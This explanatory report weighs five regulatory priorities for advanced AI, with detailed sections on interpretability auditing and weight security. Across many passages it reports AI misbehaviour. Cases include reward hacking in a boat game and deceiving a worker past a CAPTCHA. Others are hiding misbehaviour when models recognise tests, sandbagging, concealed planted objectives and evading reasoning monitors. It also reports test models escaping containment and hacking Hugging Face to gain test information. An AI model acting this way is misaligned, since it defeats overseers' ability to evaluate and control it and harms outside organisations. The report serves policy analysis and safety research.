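# Five priorities for regulating advanced AI: interpretability, security, evaluations and audits, liability, and disclosure that an AI is not human

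## What are the five priorities, and where does the list come from?

Regulation of advanced AI covers the laws and official programs that govern how companies build, protect, test and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission proposed an AI law in 2021, and the White House published a set of principles in 2022. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, writers and organizations drew up lists of what governments should demand from the companies training such models. Ezra Klein's New York Times column *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023) gave one of the shortest, with five categories he would put first: interpretability, security, evaluations and audits, liability, and what he called "for lack of a better term, humanness." Klein reported that people in the industry kept telling him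 they wanted regulation, because competition was pushing them to cut corners and no firm could slow down alone without becoming irrelevant.

### Klein's reasons

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Klein treated it as an open question, because the experts he spoke to in 2023 told him that the field had made no progress and might never make any. He wanted it all the same, and argued by analogy: if a new kind of nuclear plant gave no accurate readings on whether its core was about to blow up, he would say not to build it. He was unsure whether AI resembles such a plant, and thought that society should consider the question and not leave it to a few hundred technologists. His actual request was modest. Companies should spend more time and money finding out whether the problem has a solution. (In July 2023, in an interview with the careers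 nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he went further and suggested that Congress could demand a degree of interpretability that no major system then had.)

Klein argued for security because he thought the easiest way for China, or a group of hackers, to catch up with American AI companies was to steal their work. He found it ridiculous that the United States blocked exports of advanced chips but merely hoped that engineers in their twenties at OpenAI followed good security practice.

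He complained that the testing of large models was "voluntary, opaque and inconsistent." He cited the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration as agencies that keep unsafe products away from the public, and he wanted the government to build similar institutions for AI as well as write standards. Earlier in the same column, however, he had said that nobody understood these systems well enough to test and audit them effectively. If that was right, his third priority, evaluations and audits, depended on his first, interpretability.

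Klein's fourth priority was liability. He warned against repeating the history of social media, where the law largely exempts platforms from responsibility for what their users do. He thought AI companies would be a good deal more careful if they were at least partly liable for what their models did.

Humanness is the least familiar of the five priorities. Klein insisted that a model's personality is a design decision. A company can tune a model to give dull answers full of caveats, or build one with a sparkling personality that becomes part of people's emotional lives. Klein saw possible good in the second kind, but he suggested fairly tight limits on the personalities companies may build for children, and very tight limits on using AI companions to manipulate what people buy.

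Klein's list grew out of his disagreement with the official proposals of the time. The European draft sorted AI systems by use and set stricter requirements for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and grading papers. Klein called this a category error when applied to general-purpose models, since the same model can write code, draw up contracts or power a companion app. He also doubted that a low-risk use would stay low-risk. He imagined a personal assistant that gets a table at a fully booked restaurant by causing a disruption that makes a third of the diners cancel. He also cited a real system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the system scored more than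 it would have by racing. Klein concluded from cases like this that rules must cover the systems themselves as well as the ways people use them. By contrast, he thought the White House principles were so broad that no existing system came close to meeting them.

A rule can also apply to the company, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed for the largest AI developers. Its proposal is modeled on American financial and insurance regulation, where risky products also change quickly. Klein's five priorities include both kinds of rule, since a security rule applies mostly to a company and an evaluation concerns a particular model.

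### How companies make, release and test a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Engineers didn't choose these numbers and can't read them like ordinary program code, which is why interpretability is a research field. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and answer in a particular tone. Developers decide how human the product will seem mostly at this stage.

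All this takes a great deal of computing power. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, says that models of GPT-4's generation require thousands of specialized chips running for months. It adds that the amount of computation largely tracks a model's capabilities and the size of its risks. Only the richest organizations can afford this much computing power, so a rule for the most advanced models needs to reach only a few companies, usually called frontier developers.

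Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and cannot take them back afterward. Theft has the same effect, because the weights are a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with producing it. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with restricted access, and Meta had still not found out who when the Future of Life Institute published its brief. European guidelines on serious incidents also cover a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. They list the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from a legal research institute.

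Klein listed evaluations and audits as one item, but they are different activities. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For instance, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described a case in which the model deceived a freelance worker into getting it past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information compares a company's claims and practices with a standard. The auditor might check, for example, whether the company really ran the evaluations it reported.

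Writers in 2023 often blurred evaluation and auditing. The "third-party auditing" that the Future of Life Institute wanted was largely outsiders running benchmarks for dangerous behavior, which is a form of evaluation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, distinguished the two more clearly when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He asked for a licensing agency, specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent experts to judge whether it complied, in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*. Practice has lagged behind such proposals. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) still describes evaluation as "strikingly thin," with heavy reliance on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials that reveal little about how a system performs once people depend on it.

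Rules also differ in when they apply, a distinction that matters throughout this report. Some set conditions for building or releasing a model before any harm occurs, as drug regulators do when they require trials before sale. Liability applies afterward. Someone who was harmed sues, a court decides whether the company must pay, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful in advance. How careful they are depends partly on the legal standard. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company must pay no matter how careful it was.

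Rules that apply before harm occurs require a regulator to know what to look for, and they impose costs on every developer, including those whose models would have hurt nobody. Acting afterward avoids these problems, but somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to its source. Government enforcement after the fact shares this difficulty with private lawsuits. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that such enforcement often starts from bad press, a whistleblower or a consumer complaint. The hardest work therefore falls to people with few resources, and victims without a public platform may get no redress.

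### The same items in other lists

The Future of Life Institute published its brief on April 12, 2023, four days before Klein's column, as a companion to its open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the largest AI experiments. Luke Muehlhauser (2023) published a third list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, the day after the column. He worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, though without shares or pay, and he offered the ideas as his own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) keeps a standing list, *Our Priorities*, which can serve as a current comparison.

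| Klein's priority | Future of Life Institute | Muehlhauser | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Public research funding | Research funding | Research funding |
| Security | Mandatory watermarks in models, to trace leaks | Strict information security, including during training | Hardened security at frontier developers |
| Evaluations and audits | Third-party audit and certification before deployment | Required testing, part of it by an independent auditor | Required tests for dangerous capabilities |
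| Liability | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems | Clearer liability for concrete harms | Clear liability for AI agents |
| Humanness | Disclosure that a chatbot is a chatbot | Nothing | Disclosure when automated systems impersonate humans |

Every list includes security, testing and liability as demands on companies. Interpretability is on every list too, but on the other three lists it appears only as a proposal to fund research. Muehlhauser warned that even this funding could advance AI capabilities faster than the methods for understanding them if the government specifies the research too loosely.

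The fifth item changed the most between lists. Klein's column called for limits on how companies design and profit from human-seeming systems, but not for disclosure. The Future of Life Institute and ARI ask that people be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine. This is a much weaker demand, because a company can comply without changing the system's personality. The institute came closer to Klein's worry about manipulation in a separate proposal for laws and industry standards requiring AI systems to put the user's interests first.

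Klein's list omits computing power, which both of the other 2023 lists emphasized. The Future of Life Institute wanted to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of it, and wanted national AI agencies to oversee the field. Muehlhauser proposed tracking advanced chips, requiring licenses both for large clusters of them and for developing frontier models, and installing ways to shut clusters down quickly. He thought security requirements would be hard to implement without the development license, because a government cannot protect models it does not know are being developed. If he is right, at least one of Klein's priorities, security, depends on a measure missing from Klein's list, though Klein said the list was not exhaustive.

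The overlap should carry less weight than it might seem to. The three lists of 2023 appeared within a week of one another, Klein had read and praised the institute's recommendations, and Muehlhauser wrote that none of his ideas were original to him. He added that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do net harm. So the agreement mainly shows which ideas were circulating among people already worried about AI. The reception was cooler outside that circle. Lizka (2023) reposted Muehlhauser's list to an online forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, and one reader there relayed the objections of the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, but he opposed placing liability for a general-purpose technology on its supplier. Another commenter thought any regulation premature.

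### Where the law stands in December 2026

Several governments have since acted. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *They Asked for Regulation*. New York has passed the RAISE Act, written by the state legislator Alex Bores, who was Klein's guest in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The EU AI Act, which LawAI describes as the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for AI, now contains provisions on general-purpose models, which Klein had found missing from the draft.

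The White House issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, but in June 2026 another order set up what a Hoover Institution paper calls a voluntary evaluation framework. By July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had both received government approval for their latest models before releasing them widely. There is also a White House accord on AI, and several bills are before Congress. A federal statute could displace the state laws, which is known as preemption. ARI opposes preemption until strong federal safeguards are in place.

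## Can a law require that AI models be understood from the inside?

Since 2023, when experts told Klein that interpretability might never work, researchers have built tools that identify some of what happens inside a model. Anthropic uses them to examine its models before release, and they have revealed problems that did not show up in the models' answers. But nobody has a test that a regulator could use to check whether a developer understands its model. A law can therefore require companies to examine their models' internals or let outsiders do so, but it cannot yet define what counts as passing.

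### How the tools work

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which it passes to the next layer. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but the activations change with every input. Interpretability researchers mostly study the activations.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A researcher might collect the activations from a thousand honest statements and a thousand lies, then fit a list of weights w so that the score w·h is high when the activation h comes from a lie and low when it doesn't. The probe can then score new text as the model produces it. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that tends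 to accompany lying rather than lying itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One group trained several models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another group tried to identify those models. Deception probes correctly flagged one of them, but also flagged harmless models that the first group had taught odd habits, such as using double negatives.

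Researchers can also steer a model by adding or subtracting a direction like w while it is running. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown misaligned behavior in 0% of the company's tests, largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted the direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A regulator who had seen only the 0% figure would have underestimated the model's tendency toward misaligned behavior.

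A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to get a full inventory. Single neurons make poor entries for one, because a model packs in more concepts than it has neurons and most neurons respond to a jumble of them. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of them:

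h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A penalty during training keeps nearly all the weights f at zero. The few directions left active, called features, often match something a person can name. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When the company amplified one of them, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. An intervention like this is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

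The inventory is far from complete. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned little. The labels can also be unreliable. People or other AI models write them afterward, by looking at the text that activates each feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

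Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin." The trace explains one answer in some detail, but an auditor can't use it to predict what the model will do with a different question. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects a model to contain.

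The newest tools describe activations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of an input word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, so a description scores well only if it carries information about the activation. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, though in practice they become more informative as it continues.

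Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test but its output did not mention this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. The descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

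These descriptions are so fluent that they are easy to trust too much. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that they can leave information out or add plausible details that the activation does not support, possibly because the describing model defaults to its own language patterns. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against critics' suspicion that a verbalizer may simply paraphrase the text the model is reading. The test gave the same text to three versions of one model, each separately trained to conceal a word. The verbalizer produced three different answers, which paraphrase cannot explain. It had been trained only on the original model, which matters because auditors will often receive a modified copy of a model and cannot practically train a new verbalizer for each one. Even so, a description is a lead for an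 auditor to follow up, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked theirs with other methods before relying on them.

### Blind tests of the tools

The best-known trial of these methods is Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from a group led by Anthropic. Developers often train a model with an automated grader, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The group first trained a model on invented documents describing flaws in such graders, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and the model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Further training taught the model to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams that knew none of this then looked for anything wrong. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective.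 The fourth team did not find it, and could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

The result supports giving auditors deep access, but we can't tell from it how much access to the model's internals contributed, because the three successful teams also had the training data, where a good search could find the invented documents. Amodei claims only that some of the teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

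A human team can play such a game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the humans with an AI investigator and repeated the exercise on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some models subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Half the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess. The investigator, a small Claude model, could chat with its target and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

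The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most effective tools worked from the outside. The best one used a helper model to write many varied fragments of raw text for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. One tool, which steered models toward honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads.

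Looking inside the model helped in particular cases. With chat alone, the investigator spotted one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and with a sparse autoencoder it did so in 8. But a tool that forced the model to begin its replies with chosen words succeeded in 15. Some failures were due to the investigator rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

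*AuditBench* probably understates what internal tools can do today. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the evidence, and the text-writing tools have since improved. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a deliberately misaligned model, investigators using it beat the alternatives, sometimes without access to the training data. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise diffusely in ordinary training. A regulator would worry mostly about the diffuse kind, and nobody has a set of such cases with known answers for testing the tools.

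### How far the science has come

In his essay, Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal most of what is wrong with a model. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, expecting a dependable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

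Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that, over the year to late 2026, the team moved toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before this update. So two leading teams have stepped back from the kind of understanding that a strict law would require. Both still have faith in the tools. Lindsey's reasons for the shift include a growing need for them, since Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy the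 methods that inspect activations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, are much more pessimistic. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they guess that the field would have to be 50 to 5,000 times further along to handle the big problems, though they call a similar figure of theirs "not a calculated figure." They compare today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. This comparison is more useful than the numerical guess because it shows what it would mean to understand a program completely, which no one claims to do for a frontier model.

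In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the White House, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. When pressed, a partner at the firm conceded that it was not true.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a person or a second AI model can read it and step in. This written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening. The technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster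 than the institute had expected. Lindsey describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, regulators lose evidence that they could read without special tools, and the case for examining activations grows.

### Five rules a legislature could write

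Five kinds of rule could follow from all this. They differ a good deal in how easily anyone could catch a company breaking them.

| Rule | What a developer would have to do | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| No release without understanding | Show that it understands the model before selling it | The release is public, but with no agreed test officials must judge each case themselves |
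| Best available tools | Examine each model internally with current methods | Inspectors read the test records and rerun a sample |
| Auditors' access to internals | Open weights and activations to outside examiners | The auditor reports a refusal, and file fingerprints on the company's servers show whether it examined the model on sale |
| Preservation of visible reasoning | Avoid training that teaches models to hide their reasoning | Training records and whistleblowers; outside tests give only indirect signs |
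| Public research funding | Nothing | Companies have no duty to breach, and ordinary grant oversight catches misspending |

Klein argued for the first rule in his 80,000 Hours interview. He thought a demand that companies "achieve X before you can release a product" could win politically, but a promise to slow them down could not. His example of X was interpretability, a requirement he said would have made every major system "null and void." He admitted that interpretability might be impossible. By his account, people had told Senator Chuck Schumer the same about explainability, and Schumer kept it in his framework for AI legislation anyway.

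Whether a law requiring that AI models be understood would prohibit today's systems depends on how it defines understanding. Every frontier model would fail if the law required the kind of understanding Deep Blue's engineers had of their system. If the developer only had to examine the model with internal tools and report the results, recent Claude models would pass. Even if that rule were intended to stop the industry, it would mainly affect companies without an interpretability team. Amodei's target is between these two standards, and current systems would probably fail it too. Even with the best tool in *AuditBench* and ten guesses per run, the investigator missed the planted behavior about four times in ten.

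Klein's rule would initially act as a ban, because nobody can yet meet its standard. He would hardly object to that, since he wanted to slow the companies down by making them build something better. But unlike a ban, his rule would give companies a strong reason to pay for interpretability research, because they could sell their models once they understood them.

That incentive works only if the company can tell when it has succeeded. Operators of a nuclear plant, Klein's comparison, measure temperature and pressure against known limits, but interpretability has no equivalent measurements. Officials would have to reject every model or accept whatever evidence developers chose to submit. Klein feared a similar problem with premature audits, which he called "audit-washing." Amodei opposes a mandate for a similar reason, saying it isn't clear what a law should require. He runs a company that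 would be subject to such a law, but the evidence from blind tests supports his view. A legislature that wants a pause would do better to enact one openly, with verifiable conditions for lifting it.

A duty to use the best available tools avoids the impossible standard but raises the question of which tools are best. In *AuditBench*, the best tool depended on how each model had acquired its behavior, and it usually did not look inside the model at all. The tools also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and by October *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) described an improved replacement. A law that named particular methods would be out of date before it took effect. Amodei would instead require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Inspectors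 can compare a disclosure with the company's internal records, and competitors and researchers can see which companies do less than others. A company could still run every tool and ignore the results, so the disclosure would need to cover what the tools found and what the company did about it.

Giving auditors access to a model's internals has more evidence behind it than any other rule that binds companies. In the Marks experiment, only one team lacked access to the weights and training data, and it was the only team to fail. The rule also doesn't depend on settled science, because auditors can use whatever methods work at the time, from inside or outside the model. Access can range from a few extra permissions to possession of the weights, and each additional person who handles the weights adds to the risk of theft. Access also doesn't guarantee success. Taylor and colleagues gave their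 investigators the models' activations, but the investigators still could not reliably tell the models that were hiding their abilities from the harmless ones.

A law to preserve models' visible reasoning would be hard to write. If a developer notices a model writing out plans to cheat and trains it to stop, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plans down. A law could forbid this kind of training, and inspectors could look for it in the training records. But visible reasoning can also become less informative when a developer has done nothing wrong, because a more capable model needs fewer written steps. A rule that required reasoning to stay readable would penalize companies for making better models, but much of the decline would continue if the rule covered only training methods. The training rule still seems worth having, since it would place little burden on companies and would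 protect evidence that auditors can use now.

Public funding for interpretability, which the other three lists all proposed, has support even from people who doubt that the field will catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, partly because a grantmaker can tell good research from bad more easily in interpretability than in their own field. They also warn that the research may never catch up at the current pace, because each new generation of models is much more complex than the last. Funding wouldn't give a regulator any power over a model that is about to go on sale, but it could pay for developing an agreed way to measure whether an audit would have found a serious problem, which the strict rule lacks.

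### The right to an explanation

European law already gives people a right that sounds similar. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the explanation involved trade secrets, a court or data protection authority would have to weigh them against her right. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a related right for certain high-risk uses of AI. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the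 organization that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These rights protect an individual after a decision, and the duty falls on whoever made the decision, often a bank or an employer rather than the model's developer. But they can still keep a model out of a market. Amodei says companies cannot use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. This is close to a narrower version of Klein's proposal, in which Congress would demand interpretability "particularly for AI that does X."

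But an organization can often explain a decision without knowing anything about activations. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which a company can find out by changing the inputs and rerunning the system. This test would reveal nothing about a hidden objective like the one Marks and colleagues planted, unless the objective affected that customer's case. Better interpretability tools would not necessarily help the customer either. The Court ruled that handing over a complex formula is not an explanation, and a complete map of the circuits behind the decision to refuse her would be even harder for her to read.

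## What should a security rule protect, and from whom?

Engineers know far more about guarding a file than about reading a model's activations, so a legislature can demand more in security than in interpretability. Klein and the others who listed regulatory priorities in 2023 mainly wanted to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. In the summer of 2026, models under test broke into other organizations' computers, so a security rule now also has to protect outsiders from the model. Some measures do both, but securing the weights doesn't by itself stop the model from attacking others.

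### What a thief would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, uses cost figures to support the case for guarding weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

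How much a model's security matters depends on what the model can do. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model, Astra, its top risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical," for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Whoever stole Astra would get that ability without the safeguards OpenAI built for its release.

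Klein was right that theft would undercut the export controls on chips, since a rival could skip the training run. But the controls would still be of some use, because the rival would need chips to run the stolen model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once. It would also have to steal or train the next model.

The public record contains little evidence of stolen model weights. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. RAND warned against taking comfort from so few cases, because the most capable intruders usually go unnoticed for years. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public. These are fair reasons for caution, but they also mean that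 outsiders can't tell whether theft of weights is rare or well hidden.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their people, money, time and existing access. The experts then helped estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each kind of attack. Each security level describes the protection a company would need to stop the corresponding class of attacker.

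| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop | What the level demands, in broad terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Protections that practically every technology company has |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Established good practice throughout the company |
| 3 | A criminal group with several months and up to $1 million, or a dishonest employee | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and interfaces that let staff use a model without copying it |
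| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | More layers of defense, and tighter control of hardware, buildings and suppliers |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and specially built hardware |

Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and copying a single terabyte at one megabit per second would take about three months. A company that limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights therefore has time to notice a theft. Training methods and architecture take up much less space, which is one reason RAND concentrated on weights.

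RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about states, so the top two levels rest on the most disputed judgments. The attacker classes may also be going out of date. Nevo, RAND's lead author, warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that AI models would increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can use a model like Astra, it may manage attacks that RAND's experts thought only a state could carry out, and a company that met level 3 in 2024 could fall short of it without changing anything. A law that copied RAND's checklist would have this problem, while one that named the attacker and left the measures to a regulator could adapt more easily.

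### Where the companies stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that no company publicly states which level it has reached, so the speaker could offer only a personal estimate. Companies instead publish a mixture of aims and measures. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a government that singled the company out. This aim corresponds roughly to level 3.

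OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarizes the protections for model weights, which include encryption, approval by more than one person and restrictions on outgoing traffic. These measures are sensible and similar to those RAND recommends. But listing them doesn't show that they work together, which matters because the attackers RAND describes need only one way in.

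Engineers are still deciding what level 5 would involve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision, and Nevo has called for a national program to reach that level. So a law requiring companies to withstand a determined state would demand something no company has yet shown it can do.

### What weight security does not stop

A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give the same answers. The copy is usually incomplete, because it learns only from answers to the questions the rival asked, and the rival still has to pay for training. RAND included distillation in its list of 38 attacks, though its experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

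Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can pay for access and train its own model on the outputs. The developer has to monitor how customers use the model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this after release by looking for suspicious patterns across several accounts. A security rule could require such monitoring, though customers would lose some privacy.

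Insiders are a harder problem, and RAND's experts largely agreed about it. An employee who works with the weights already has some of the access that an outside thief would have to gain. Limits on copying can help stop employees from taking the weights, but employees who leave still know how the company trained the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways in which the research ideas and training methods that make better models possible could leak. Some of these ideas and methods can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

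Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once a model is public, RAND observes, guarding particular copies has no value. According to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, but the developer can no longer see how people use or misuse the model. A rule that covers only private weights can therefore punish a company for letting thieves take a model it could lawfully have published. Such a rule makes sense as a protection for the public only if somebody also decides which models are too dangerous to publish.

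### When the model is the intruder

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and blamed an autonomous AI system, but it didn't know which model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found that the models had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

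OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also quoted OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The models could have changed Hugging Face's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

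OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new controls would add about 20% to the computing cost of parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." The company was also worried about Astra, which had played no part in the breach.

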